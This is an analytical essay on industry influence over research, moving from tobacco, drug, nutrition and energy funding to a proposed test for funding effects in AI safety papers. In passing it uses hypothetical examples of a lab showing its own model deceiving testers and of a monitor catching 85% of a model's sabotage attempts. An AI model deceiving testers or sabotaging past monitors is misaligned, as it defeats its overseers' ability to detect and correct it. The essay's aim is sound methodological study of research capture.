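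### Paying scientists who disagree with you

In 1954, after a prominent paper linked smoking to cancer, American cigarette companies set up an organisation that became the Council for Tobacco Research. By 1994 it had given 1,038 researchers more than $243 million, according to *Tobacco Money Lights Up a Debate* (Cohen, 1996). A board of respected scientists reviewed most of the applications, and the members who spoke to Cohen said the companies never interfered. However, the companies had chosen the original board, and it included nobody known to believe that cigarettes caused disease.

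*What scientists funded by the tobacco industry believe about the hazards* (Cummings, Sciandra and colleagues, 1991) surveyed scientists with Council grants. The vast majority believed that smoking was an addiction that caused a wide range of serious, often fatal diseases. Time's *Smoke Gets In Their Eyes* reported that 93% "strongly believe" that smoking causes most lung cancer deaths. The companies were still publicly denying that anyone had proved this.

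The survey did not follow people over time, so it cannot show what the scientists believed before they got their grants. Cummings worked at a cancer institute, and grantees who doubted the dangers of smoking may have been less willing to answer. But 93% of those surveyed held the opposite view to their sponsor, so the money had clearly not changed many of their minds.

Cohen found that the Council mainly paid for basic biology, such as how genes switch on and off and how certain genes contribute to cancer. In 1989 only one in six grantees said their research had anything to do with the link between smoking and health.

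The Council's former scientific director, Harmon McAllister, disputed the charge that its research was irrelevant in testimony for the tobacco companies, *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D*. He argued that basic research was the way to understand how smoking might cause disease, and that Council money had supported the work behind the main theory of how smoking contributes to emphysema. He also counted about 450 citations of Council-funded work in the US Surgeon General's reports on smoking between 1966 and 1994. The citations are good evidence that the research was sound and sometimes relevant, but they do not show that an independent funder with the same money would have chosen the same subjects.

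The companies kept more sensitive work out of the Council's scientific review. Between 1966 and 1991, they and their lawyers picked 139 of these "special projects", worth about $18 million. A lawyer at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote in 1978 that the industry had designed such projects to find scientists who might testify for it. One recipient, the epidemiologist Theodor Sterling, told Cohen that his investigations were entirely independent and that he had only recently learned that lawyers were involved. He may well have been right about his independence, since a company looking for a witness does not need to change the views of someone who already agrees with it.

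The companies also gained from grantees who thought cigarettes killed people. When the Council's president testified to Congress in 1994, he named three former grantees who had won Nobel Prizes, including Harold Varmus, by then the director of the NIH. In 1990 the cigarette maker R.J. Reynolds cited the Council in a letter to a school whose pupils had written about the dangers of smoking, and said scientists did not know what caused the diseases linked to it. A committee at Massachusetts General Hospital concluded that the Council had not interfered in the scientists' research but had "exploited their reputations." *Tobacco industry scientific advisors* (Warner 1991) adds that the Council's advisory board never publicly contradicted the industry.

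Research on other causes of a disease can help a company too, even if the findings are true and important, because it draws attention away from the company's product. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) calls this industrial distraction.

The tobacco survey suggests that researchers' beliefs are a poor test for capture in AI safety. A lab could correctly point out that the researchers it funds are very worried about AI, but outsiders would learn little from this, because the researchers' reputations might still reassure lawmakers and their grants might still steer them away from awkward questions. The comparison has limits, because tobacco companies denied that their product was dangerous, whereas a researcher at a lab like Anthropic who worries about AI is not even disagreeing with their employer.

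### What each mechanism predicts

Researchers can detect selection by looking at who enters a field, leaves it or gets promoted, and conversion by tracking whether individuals change their views over time.

| Where to look | If selection is at work | If conversion is at work |
|---|---|---|
| Before the money or job | Successful applicants already differ from unsuccessful ones | Successful and unsuccessful applicants hold similar views |
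| The same person before and after | Little change | A move towards the industry's position |
| Departures and cancelled grants | Mostly people whose work has become unwelcome | No particular pattern |
| Promotion | People whose work suits the industry rise faster than equally able colleagues | No particular pattern |
| After the money stops | Individuals keep their views | Some individuals drift back |

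Both can happen at once, and a survey that reaches the same people twice can separate them. In a field of constant size, let s be the share of researchers who stay between the two surveys. Then

change in the field's average = s × (average change among those who stay) + (1 − s) × (newcomers' average − leavers' average).

The first term measures changes of mind and the second measures turnover. Suppose that 80 of 100 researchers stay and raise their estimate that the labs can manage the danger by 2 points. The 20 who leave had an average estimate of 30%, and the 20 who replace them average 60%. The field's average rises by 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 30 = 7.6 points, of which turnover accounts for 6. This sum leaves out promotion, which changes how much influence people have rather than who is present. A researcher could include it by weighting people according to, for example, how many students they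 supervise.

A shift in a field's views doesn't prove industry influence, whether it comes from researchers who stay changing their minds or from newcomers replacing those who leave. Researchers who stay may have learned something new, and newcomers may think differently because AI has changed since the leavers trained. To detect selection by a lab or fellowship, a study has to compare the people the organization admitted with similar people it turned away.

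Selection and conversion are harder to tell apart when researchers adjust their views before they receive anything. If a researcher drops her criticism of a lab because she hopes to work there, the prospect of a job has changed her, but a comparison of her views before and after hiring would find no conversion.

Departures cause the opposite error. Winkle turned against the drugs and lost his contracts, so a study of researchers who still had industry money a few years later would have left him out. Similarly, a survey of current Anthropic staff would miss Jacob Coxon, who left over safety concerns. If people who become more critical tend to leave, the remaining group will seem to have moved towards the lab's view even if no individual did. Studies that compare researchers' beliefs before and after they join a lab therefore need to follow the people who quit.

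### Objections to the model

Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, object that the company in Holman and Bruner's simulation knows exactly how often each scientist's method will favour the drug, which nobody could know in real life. They built a model in which the company starts ignorant and learns from each round of results whom to fund. That company could still push the scientists away from the truth, and did so more easily when their methods were more varied. The objection was never very damaging in practice, since a drug company could read Morganroth's papers to find out how he measured success, and AI labs can likewise read a researcher's papers before they make an offer.

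Another assumption is that scientists use different methods. This is clearly true of AI safety, where theorists, evaluators and interpretability researchers often disagree about what counts as progress. Many philosophers of science value such diversity because people with different assumptions can catch each other's mistakes. The simulations suggest that it also gives a sponsor more methods to choose from. But diversity led Holman and Bruner's simulated scientists to wrong answers even when no company was present, so a field that reaches a wrong answer has not necessarily been captured.

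The model probably exaggerates how stubborn scientists are. Nobody in it ever changes method, but Winkle did when he saw signs of danger. It also contains nothing like the 1989 trial that settled the matter by counting deaths, after which the consensus among cardiologists collapsed. AI safety researchers can test techniques on today's models, but not on much more capable systems that don't exist yet, so a mistaken consensus about those systems could last longer.

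Schöppl's *Industry influencing collective scientific reasoning* uses a different kind of simulation, in which scientists exchange arguments. In one version, industry steers research towards uninformative experiments, and in another it releases only misleading results from its private research. Schöppl concludes that industry influence is a plausible threat even under very optimistic assumptions. Neither strategy involves the selection that Holman and Bruner describe, so the result supports the general worry about industry more than it supports their mechanism. Simulations also can't show how often any of this happens.

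The model's most important assumption for AI safety is that scientists who run more tests train more newcomers. This is plausible for experimental work, where a researcher with more computing power can publish more. It is less plausible for theory, where one good argument can have more influence than ten papers.

If influence follows output, an independent funder can make the bias worse. Holman and Bruner added a public agency to their simulation that gave grants to the most productive scientists. Company funding had already raised its recipients' output, so the agency tended to fund them too, and the bias grew. The agency did better when it ignored company-funded work in judging a scientist's record.

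Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto doubt that a real agency could do this, because researchers' disclosures of industry funding are unreliable. It would be even harder in AI safety, where a lab may provide model access instead of money. A philanthropist who chose grantees by their publications could unknowingly amplify the labs' choices. In Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto's simulations, a funder that picked scientists at random counteracted the bias. A real funder would pay for more weak projects by choosing at random, but it could limit the waste by holding the lottery only among applications that passed a basic review.

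## Whether findings favour the funder

If either selection or conversion is at work, published research should show the same pattern, in which researchers with industry ties reach conclusions that suit the industry more often than their colleagues do. *Cannabis companies and the sponsorship of scientific research* (Grundy, Imahori and colleagues, 2023) defines this funding effect as a statistical association between industry sponsorship and favourable findings that does not depend on the quality of a study's methods. The association can also arise innocently, if companies mostly pay for studies of products that work.

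### How researchers measure it

To test whether findings favour the funder, researchers need a set of studies on roughly the same question. They find out who paid for each study and what ties its authors have to industry. Two people then separately mark each conclusion as favourable to the industry or not, ideally without knowing the funder, and a third settles disagreements. The researchers then compare how often conclusions are favourable in studies with and without industry funding or ties, allowing for differences in quality. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* (Probst, Grummich and colleagues, 2014), a plan for such a test in abdominal surgery, also allows for sample size, the number of hospitals and the standing of the journal.

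Some tests report the result as a risk ratio and others as an odds ratio, which can be much larger for the same data. *Association Between Conflicts of Interest and Authors' Positions on Harms of Varenicline* covers opinion pieces about a drug that helps people stop smoking. Of the 80 pieces with drug company funding or authors with ties to drug companies, 67 (84%) were positive about the drug, compared with 55 of the other 141 (39%). The risk ratio is 84% divided by 39%, or about 2.1. The odds ratio is 67/13 divided by 55/86, or 8.06. Reading the odds ratio as "eight times more likely" would overstate the difference almost fourfold.

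Not every study finds this effect. Probst and colleagues list 11 earlier studies of surgical research, and five of them found a significant association between industry funding and positive outcomes. In one orthopaedic sample, 86% of industry-funded studies were positive, compared with 24% of the rest. In a sample of head and neck cancer trials, the industry-funded ones were positive less often (35% against 51%), though that difference could easily be due to chance.

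### Drug and device trials

The largest body of evidence comes from medicine. In 2017, Andreas Lundh and four colleagues pooled it in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review of 75 papers for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, those papers compared more than 8,000 trials in total. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 27% more likely than other studies to report that the product worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Cochrane graded the evidence as moderate for the first figure and low for the second. Only four papers compared findings about harm, too few to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

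Poor methods did not explain the gap. Sponsored studies did as well as others on the standard checks, such as whether the researchers assigned patients to treatments at random and followed them up properly. They did better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment). But their conclusions matched their results less often (risk ratio 0.83). Lisa Bero, one of the reviewers, told the University of Sydney (2017) that there was "no validated way to detect or evaluate these subtle but systematic biases".

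Cochrane's reviewers concluded that sponsorship leads to more favourable findings. Their comparison can't establish that by itself, because the sponsored trials often tested different drugs from the independent ones, and companies may invest in better drugs.

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoids this problem by comparing trials that tested the same antidepressants or antipsychotics against the same alternatives. For example, Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, paid for 14 trials against Eli Lilly's Prozac. Effexor came out ahead in 12 of them, but in only one of the three trials that others paid for. Across the whole sample, a drug looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer or marketer sponsored the trial.

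Oostrom found that most of the gap came from unfavourable trials that were never published. The sponsored and unsponsored trials had similar patients, doses and lengths, and adjusting for these made little difference. The gap was smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require that trials be registered in advance. Oostrom also found that companies test more effective drugs and choose weaker drugs to compare them with, so a simple comparison of sponsored and independent trials mixes several causes.

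Cochrane's search for studies ended in 2015, but later work also links industry involvement to favourable findings. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of trials it co-funded. Nestle (2026), in *Meat industry*, describes an analysis of 500 studies of meat and health. Studies with industry involvement had 16.4 times the odds of a favourable conclusion about eating meat. Only 78 studies had such involvement, so the true figure could be between about 7.5 and 36.

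### Reviews of passive smoking

Many AI safety papers weigh other people's evidence and argue for a conclusion, which makes them more like review articles than drug trials. *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995. After it controlled for each review's quality, topic, year and whether it was peer reviewed, the only predictor of whether a review found passive smoking harmful was whether an author had ties to the tobacco industry.

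BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reports that reviewers with tobacco industry ties were 88 times more likely to conclude that passive smoking was harmless. The 88 is an odds ratio. If one in ten independent reviews had found no harm, it would mean that about nine in ten industry-linked reviews did, a rate nine times as high. That is still a very large gap for people reading much the same literature, though selection alone could have produced it.

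*Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias*, a much smaller study, also found a gap that quality did not explain. It covers reviews of whether artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. Three of the four reviews sponsored by sweetener companies had favourable results, against one of the 23 without industry sponsorship. Most reviews in both groups used methods with a high risk of bias. Four sponsored reviews are only weak support for the general pattern, but the study shows that quality scores can reveal little when most reviews score badly.

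### University energy centres

Almond, Du and Papp (2022), in *Favorability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centers*, tried to measure automatically how favourably 26 centres in the United States, Britain and Canada wrote about different energy sources. They sorted the centres by how much they depended on fossil fuel companies for funding. They then scored 1,168,194 sentences that mentioned particular energy sources using VADER, a program that rates the emotional tone of text from a list of scored words. Centres with heavy fossil fuel funding wrote about natural gas more positively than about wind or hydropower, and as positively as the gas industry's trade groups did. Less dependent centres were more positive about solar and hydropower than about gas.

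Jason Bordoff works at Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, one of the centres the study classed as fossil-funded. He and the Columbia economist Geoffrey Heal replied in *Response to Nature Climate Change article by Almond et al* (2025). They pointed out that VADER scores the tone of a whole sentence, so it gave a high positive score to "We are all happy because we got rid of natural gas." They examined the 1,556 passages from their own centre that mentioned natural gas and found that about a third were fragments of tables, footnotes and page headers rather than sentences. VADER had rated 68% of the passages positive. When Bordoff and Heal asked ChatGPT about the attitude to natural gas in each passage, it rated 24% positive and 65% neutral.

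This shows that VADER greatly exaggerated Columbia's enthusiasm for gas, but not that the difference between centres is false. Bordoff and Heal did not rescore the other centres, and if VADER exaggerates every centre's enthusiasm equally, correcting it would not change the difference between them. Their complaint about the comparison group is more damaging. Columbia's centre writes about gas pipelines, markets and the war in Ukraine, while many of the centres with less fossil fuel money concentrate on climate and sustainability. Controlling for the quality of the reports would not fix this, because a good report on the security of gas supplies will still sound different from a good report on methane leaks.

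Bordoff and Heal also accuse Almond and colleagues of highlighting only the results that suited them. In *Comments on Almond et al* (2025), they note that the centres with less fossil fuel money were more favourable towards oil, even though most of the oil and gas companies that fund energy centres earn far more from oil than from gas. Bordoff has an obvious interest in the matter, but anyone can check these points against the data. The study by Almond and colleagues is therefore weak evidence of a funding effect, and is more useful as a warning to anyone who wants to score thousands of AI safety papers by machine.

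### What the tobacco documents revealed

Statistical tests can show that sponsored studies differ from others without showing how the difference arose. In the case of tobacco, lawsuits released millions of pages of company documents that filled this gap. Barnes, Hammond and Glantz (2006), in *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study of Secondhand Tobacco Smoke*, used about 500 of them to reconstruct how one influential study came about. (This is Richard Barnes, a different researcher from Deborah Barnes.)

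In the early 1990s the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration was moving towards restrictions on smoking at work. The tobacco industry's lobbying body adopted a research plan to discourage a ban, which included collecting data to show that workers' exposure was too low to matter. R.J. Reynolds then proposed a national survey. An industry research centre paid for it and gave the contract for interpreting the data to Roger Jenkins, a chemist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The centre's scientific board did not review the project. In the survey, 1,564 non-smokers wore air samplers at work and away from it, and the study concluded that smoky homes exposed people to two to four times as much smoke as smoky workplaces did.

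The result depended on what counted as a smoky workplace. More than half of the study's "smoking workplaces" allowed smoking only in designated areas, and typical nicotine levels were 6.5 times higher where smoking was unrestricted. The same data supported a ban when Barnes and colleagues reorganised them. They found that working among smokers roughly doubled the total exposure of people who already lived with a smoker and raised it more than tenfold for people from smoke-free homes.

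The documents also showed that R.J. Reynolds scientists designed the study, collected the samples and analysed them. The published paper acknowledged them but did not list them as authors, which drew a complaint in an internal memo that they "were not granted their rightful recognition as coauthors". In 1997 a judge refused to let Jenkins testify about the study because the company's role made its reliability doubtful. Jenkins did show some independence from the company. He had complained in 1993 that the sample contained too few people exposed at both home and work, and he later published papers showing that workplace restrictions reduced exposure, though only after the hearings had ended.

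Barnes and colleagues needed the documents to learn who controlled the study and why, but anyone could have spotted the misleading definition in the study's own tables. Outsiders can look for the same kind of problem in AI research wherever authors publish enough of their data.

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* describes a possible example from technology research, in which Meta's researchers used looser statistical standards for benefits than for harms. In a study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, they accepted results with a p-value below 0.1, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least that strong less than one time in ten. In studies of possible harm to the 2020 US election, they used stricter standards that corrected for the number of outcomes tested. One of these studies found 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform.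 The p-value was 0.015 before correction and 0.076 after it, so the researchers treated the result as not significant, although it would have passed the standard used for well-being. Correcting for many outcomes is good practice. The problem is applying it only to the harms, though different teams may have made those choices for honest reasons.

### What authors have to disclose

All of these tests required researchers to know who had paid for what. Reports of clinical trials usually name their funders. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors recommends that every article also state its authors' ties to companies that its content might affect, and its standard form covers shares and free materials as well as money. Since 2017 anyone has been able to search these statements in PubMed, the main database of medical papers. Grundy and colleagues ran 254 searches for the names of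 Canadian cannabis companies and their subsidiaries and found 156 articles whose authors had declared ties. Of the 54 that reported support for the study itself, about a quarter mentioned help other than money, such as free products or access to data.

American researchers can also check doctors' statements against Open Payments, a government database in which drug and device makers must report what they pay doctors and teaching hospitals. AI companies have no comparable duty to report what they pay the researchers who study them.

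*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that authors must disclose competing interests from the past three years at Nature, four at PNAS and five at Science. A researcher who left a lab four and a half years ago would therefore have to disclose the job in Science but not in Nature or PNAS.

NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, instructs authors to declare their funding and any related financial activities outside the work. Shares in an AI lab would plainly count, but early access to an unreleased model might not, because no money changes hands. Much AI safety work is published outside conferences and journals, in company reports, blog posts and forum posts, where disclosure depends largely on the author's habits.

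### How many ties go undeclared

Disclosure rules help only if authors follow them, and in social media research most do not. Bak-Coleman and colleagues searched public records for 295 papers in Science, Nature, PNAS and related journals. In 49% of the papers, at least one author had worked for, written with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft within the journal's disclosure period, but only 20% showed any link to industry. Among the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had such ties.

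The definition is broad. An author who had once written a paper with a Google employee would count, even if the new paper was about Facebook, and many people would not consider that a competing interest. But the search also missed many ties, because public records rarely reveal shares, gifts or consulting. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared those records with the CVs of the journals' academic editors, the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. About a third of the papers with an academic editor had an editor with recent industry ties, and none of the papers mentioned those ties.

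AI research has had less thorough audits. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, found that 28% of papers on language technology had at least one author from industry, rising to more than one in three in 2024. Those affiliations are visible to every reader, so the figures don't measure how much goes undeclared. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises a proposal on AI policy in which five of the 17 authors did not disclose positions at companies that new rules might affect. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research. This single example is weak evidence of how often such omissions happen.

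Undeclared ties make a funding effect harder to detect. If a test counts researchers with hidden ties as independent, the difference between funded and independent researchers will look smaller than it is. A test that relies on authors' own disclosures could therefore miss a real effect.

### A test for AI safety papers

Nobody appears to have published a test of the funding effect in AI safety papers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues left the comparison of findings in social media research to future work. Papers can be sorted by funder. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) divides AI papers in general into those with industry funding, other funding or no funding. It is harder to decide which conclusions favour the funder.

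A workable test would code specific claims about a named lab, its models or a technique it relies on. Coders could count a claim as favourable to the lab if accepting it would give someone less reason to want the lab to delay, restrict or change what it is doing.

| Subject of the claim | Favourable to the lab | Unfavourable to the lab |
|---|---|---|
| A safety technique | It works well enough to rely on | It fails under realistic conditions |
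| A model's behaviour | Existing safeguards keep the risk low | The model gets around the safeguards |
| A lab's safety policy | It covers the main risks | It leaves an important risk uncovered |
| Regulation | Voluntary commitments are enough | Governments need to impose limits |

The coders would record the paper's view of how dangerous AI is separately from its view of whether the labs can manage the danger.

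Coders have biases too. One solution is to pair somebody who works at a lab with a known critic of the labs, and have them agree on the coding rules using a practice set before they see the other papers. Grundy and colleagues did something similar with a tenth of their articles and reached 85% agreement. Another person should first remove authors' names, employers and acknowledgements. This will not always hide the funder, since a paper that describes experiments on an unreleased model nearly reveals who helped with it. The coders should guess each paper's funder, so the researchers can check whether the result holds among the papers where the coders guessed wrong.

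The researchers would then group each paper by its authors' closest tie, such as current employment, past employment, a grant, shares, free access or none. To find undisclosed ties, they would need to check CVs and lab announcements as well as disclosure statements. Grants from philanthropists with stakes in a lab should form a separate group, because counting them as independent would leave one of the main suspicions about the field untested.

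People with no industry ties could be hard to find. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities in which 88% of AI faculty had at some point received money from large technology companies or worked for them. *Conflicts of Interest Among Authors of Systematic Reviews and Meta-analyses* had the opposite problem. It set out to test reviews of melanoma treatments but found that industry had funded none of the 23.

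Detecting a funding effect also takes a large sample. If 40% of independent papers are favourable to the lab, and lab ties have the same effect as Cochrane found for the conclusions of drug and device studies (a risk ratio of 1.34), then 54% of papers with lab ties would be favourable. A study would need about 210 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. If 40% of the papers in both groups were favourable, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio would run from about 0.79 to 1.26. That would be evidence against a funding effect as large as the one in medicine, though a smaller one could still exist. The evidence would be stronger if researchers with lab ties were harsher on the labs than other researchers were.

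A positive result would be harder to interpret, because lab researchers' better access to models could also produce it. To avoid this problem, researchers could use Oostrom's method and compare only cases in which different groups tested the same technique on the same model.

Comparisons between rival labs would be especially useful. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's researchers each rated the other lab's techniques lower than that lab's own researchers did, the general skill of lab researchers could not explain the difference. Rivals also have reasons to be harsh, which is probably why Oostrom found a larger effect when comparing only industry-funded trials. The comparison would therefore show that interests affect ratings, but not whose ratings were right.

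### Papers without a clear winner

A drug trial has an obvious favourable outcome for its funder, but many AI safety papers do not. A paper that maps how a model represents grammar helps no company in particular. A paper in which a lab shows its own model deceiving testers looks bad for the product but good for the lab's reputation.

The varenicline study dealt with part of this problem by comparing clearly positive articles with all the others, including those whose position was unclear. Coders of AI safety papers could likewise put papers that take no side in an unclear category, and report how many there were. If 70% of papers fell into it, the test would cover only the other 30%. For papers like the one on deception, the researchers need to set a rule in advance for which findings favour a lab. They could show a list of possible findings to people who work on lab policy and people who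 oppose the labs, and ask which ones a lab would be glad to see published. Findings on which the two groups disagreed would go into the unclear category.

Cochrane's comparison of results with conclusions avoids much of the difficulty, because nobody has to decide what a whole paper means for the industry. Suppose a monitoring system catches 85% of a model's attempts at sabotage. One author might call the system effective, while another might warn that it misses 15% of attempts. Coders could read the results with the summary removed, write their own conclusions, and compare them with the authors'. If authors with lab ties consistently interpreted their own results more favourably than authors without such ties, better access to models would be a poor explanation for the difference.

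Language models could apply these rules to thousands of papers. Unlike VADER, they can judge a paper's attitude to a particular subject, but the companies under study make them. Researchers would have to check a sample of the scores against those of human coders, and should not rely on Claude alone to score papers about Anthropic.

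## Which questions get studied

Comparing favourable and unfavourable findings cannot show which subjects researchers have not studied, because the comparison includes only papers that were written. For example, it would not reveal the Council for Tobacco Research's preference for basic biology.

Topic drift is a change over time in the share of a field's work that goes to each subject. Every field drifts as researchers solve old problems and find new ones. Drift is evidence of capture only if researchers with industry ties drift more than others do, and towards subjects that suit the industry.

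### How to measure drift

Researchers first sort a field's papers into topics, then work out each topic's share of the papers for every year and type of funder. They can compare any two sets of shares with the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

D = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … + |pₖ − qₖ|)

Here p₁ is the first topic's share in one set of papers and q₁ is its share in the other. The distance is the smallest percentage of papers that would have to change topic for the two sets to match. It is 0% if the shares are identical and 100% if the sets have no topic in common.

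The table gives invented shares for a field with three topics.

| Topic | Lab-tied papers, 2021 | Other papers, 2021 | Lab-tied papers, 2026 | Other papers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | 45% | 35% | 65% | 45% |
| Testing | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Harms in use | 25% | 35% | 5% | 25% |

In 2021 the two groups are ½ × (10 + 0 + 10) = 10 points apart, and by 2026 they are 20 points apart. The lab-tied papers shift by 20 points and the other papers by 10, in the same direction. Whatever moved the other papers would probably have moved the lab-tied ones too, so only the extra 10 points suggest that lab ties made a difference. Even those 10 points could understate the effect of lab ties if the other researchers have followed the labs' lead.

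Small sets of papers also differ by chance. If both groups really gave 50%, 30% and 20% of their work to the three topics, samples of 100 papers from each would typically be about 8 points apart. To allow for this, researchers can shuffle the funder labels among the papers a few thousand times and count how often the shuffled groups are at least as far apart as the real ones.

A topic's share of papers can be misleading when a field grows. If papers on harms from AI in use fall from 30% of 100 papers to 15% of 300, their number has risen from 30 to 45. The labs may have just paid for extra work on alignment, which is weaker evidence of capture than a fall in the number of papers on harms.

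### Switching, joining and leaving

Drift can come from researchers who change subject or from turnover. To separate the two, a study can follow individual researchers, count each of them equally and record what percentage of their papers is on a given topic. The change in the field's average is then the sum of three parts:

- Switching: a × (stayers' later share − stayers' earlier share)
- Joining: (1 − a) × (newcomers' share − stayers' earlier share)
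- Leaving: d × (stayers' earlier share − leavers' share)

Here a is the fraction of the later researchers who were already in the field, and d is the fraction of the earlier researchers who left. Unlike the formula for a field of constant size, this one works for a growing field such as AI safety.

Suppose there are 100 researchers in 2021. By 2026, 20 have left and 80 have joined, so a is 0.5 and d is 0.2.

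| Topic | Stayers, 2021 | Stayers, 2026 | Leavers, 2021 | Newcomers, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | 45% | 49% | 20% | 61% |
| Testing | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Harms in use | 25% | 21% | 50% | 9% |

Alignment training rises from 40% to 55% of the field's work. Researchers who switch subject add 0.5 × 4 = 2 points, those who join the field add 0.5 × 16 = 8, and those who leave add 0.2 × 25 = 5. The share of work on harms in use falls by 15 points, with the same breakdown. Someone who interviewed only the 80 researchers who stayed would hear that they had hardly changed subject, and might wrongly conclude that the field had not changed either.

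A researcher may switch topics because she has learned something or because the new topic has funding, so a switch does not necessarily mean that her opinions have changed. Other fields offer little guidance on this. *The ‘snowball effect’*, a paper on people who took alcohol industry money early in their careers, notes that few studies have asked researchers how they decide whether to seek industry funding.

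### Research agendas in nutrition and medicine

Alice Fabbri and colleagues searched for studies of corporate influence on research agendas in any field and found 36. Nineteen showed that industry tends to favour questions about products and activities it can market, according to the University of Sydney (2018). This is unsurprising and does not show that industry changed anyone else's research. Seven other studies are stronger evidence because they used companies' internal documents, which showed how the companies had promoted topics that supported their legal and policy positions. The remaining ten used surveys and interviews, and found that researchers were generally aware that sponsors could influence their priorities.

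*How food companies shape the nutrition research agenda*, published by Cambridge University Press, explains that Fabbri and two colleagues also searched the websites of ten large food companies for company-funded research projects, but only Coca-Cola and a Mars research centre gave enough detail. Their 37 projects had led to 204 publications, of which about 40% dealt with physical activity and only about 10% with highly processed food. Akl and Khamis (2019) cite this contrast in *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* as a way for companies to avoid blame. They also describe a study of Spanish health organisations funded by Coca-Cola, in which 70% of the articles focused on inactivity rather than sugar as a cause of obesity.

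The 40% figure fits press reports that Coca-Cola wanted to draw attention away from sugary drinks. But it has no comparison group, so it does not show whether nutrition researchers without industry money study exercise any less. Because eight of the ten companies are missing, it may also reflect Coca-Cola more than the food industry as a whole.

Two earlier studies compared funders. One of them, *Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda* (Fabbri, Chartres and colleagues, 2017), examined 213 trials of diets and other nutritional measures against obesity. Two thirds of the industry-funded trials tested changes to specific nutrients, and industry-funded trials were significantly less likely than others to study eating behaviour. A company can advertise an added nutrient on the packet but has little to gain from a finding that people should eat out less.

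The other study found no such difference. *Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda*, a second paper by Fabbri, Chartres and Bero (2017), examined 121 cohort studies, which follow people's diets and health over time. Ten of them (8.3%) disclosed food industry funding. Nearly half of the 121 considered highly processed food. If the industry-funded researchers had been avoiding that subject, the shortfall would have been distinguishable from chance only if at most one of the ten studies had covered it. The result is therefore compatible with no skewing of topics or with a good deal of it.

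Evidence from outside nutrition is also divided. Testoni, García Carrillo and colleagues (2021), in *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?*, cite two studies that found industry ties had skewed university research and three that found no significant skewing. They criticise both groups of studies for relying on case studies or on what researchers and officials said, since people may not notice what has influenced them. They add that looking only at direct links misses universities that take their priorities from another university that works with a company. These are good reasons to doubt a finding of no influence, but they are not evidence that influence occurred.

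Testoni and colleagues mapped 95,415 articles published between 1999 and 2018 in the 30 most cited health journals. Drug companies such as Roche and Merck were among the 200 most prominent institutions. About 40% of the most frequent technical terms came from molecular biology and 15% from cancer research, while only 1% concerned the germs and carriers behind recent epidemics. The researchers conclude that drug companies help to set the agenda. Their maps show that companies and universities often write papers together, but not who chose the subject. Molecular biology also grew partly because its tools improved.

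Companies can also influence which questions researchers study within a topic. Akl and Khamis cite an overview of clinical trials which found that most industry-funded trials compared the company's drug with a placebo, another of its own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. Counting papers by disease would not reveal this pattern, but patients and doctors would lack a comparison with a rival's drug.

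Money can affect a young field quickly by creating jobs. Grundy and colleagues recount that a month after Canada legalised cannabis in October 2018, two universities announced research posts sponsored by cannabis companies. The subjects included the drug's medical potential and how to grow it in a cold climate. Everyone appointed to such a post counts as a newcomer in the formula above, even if no existing researcher changes subject.

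### What labs and universities publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed comparison of topics in AI safety research. It compares five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). It draws on 9,439 generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025, collected from a public database and from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites.

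Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words such as "risk" and "alignment", then used an OpenAI language model to filter the results, which left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. A model also sorted each paper into one of eight categories. To avoid counting joint work twice, they divided the credit by author, so if two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, they credited the company with half the paper and half its citations.

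The companies' papers were cited far more often on average. Across all generative AI research, 1,527 company papers averaged 78 citations each (119,845 in total), while 3,578 university papers averaged 22 (78,858 in total). Google DeepMind had 69,453 citations, more than the top four universities combined. In safety research alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities.

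A few famous papers can dominate citation totals. A well-known OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which the data left out, has about 13,000 citations, compared with 17,709 for everything else OpenAI published. Citations are therefore a better measure of which papers other researchers found useful than of how a lab divides its effort.

Judging by the number of papers, the companies increasingly concentrated their effort on alignment and on testing and evaluating models, mostly before release. They published little on policy or on the effects of products in use, and by the end of the period almost all the work on ethics and bias came from universities. Safety as a whole still made up a larger share of the companies' generative AI papers (16%) than of the universities' (12%).

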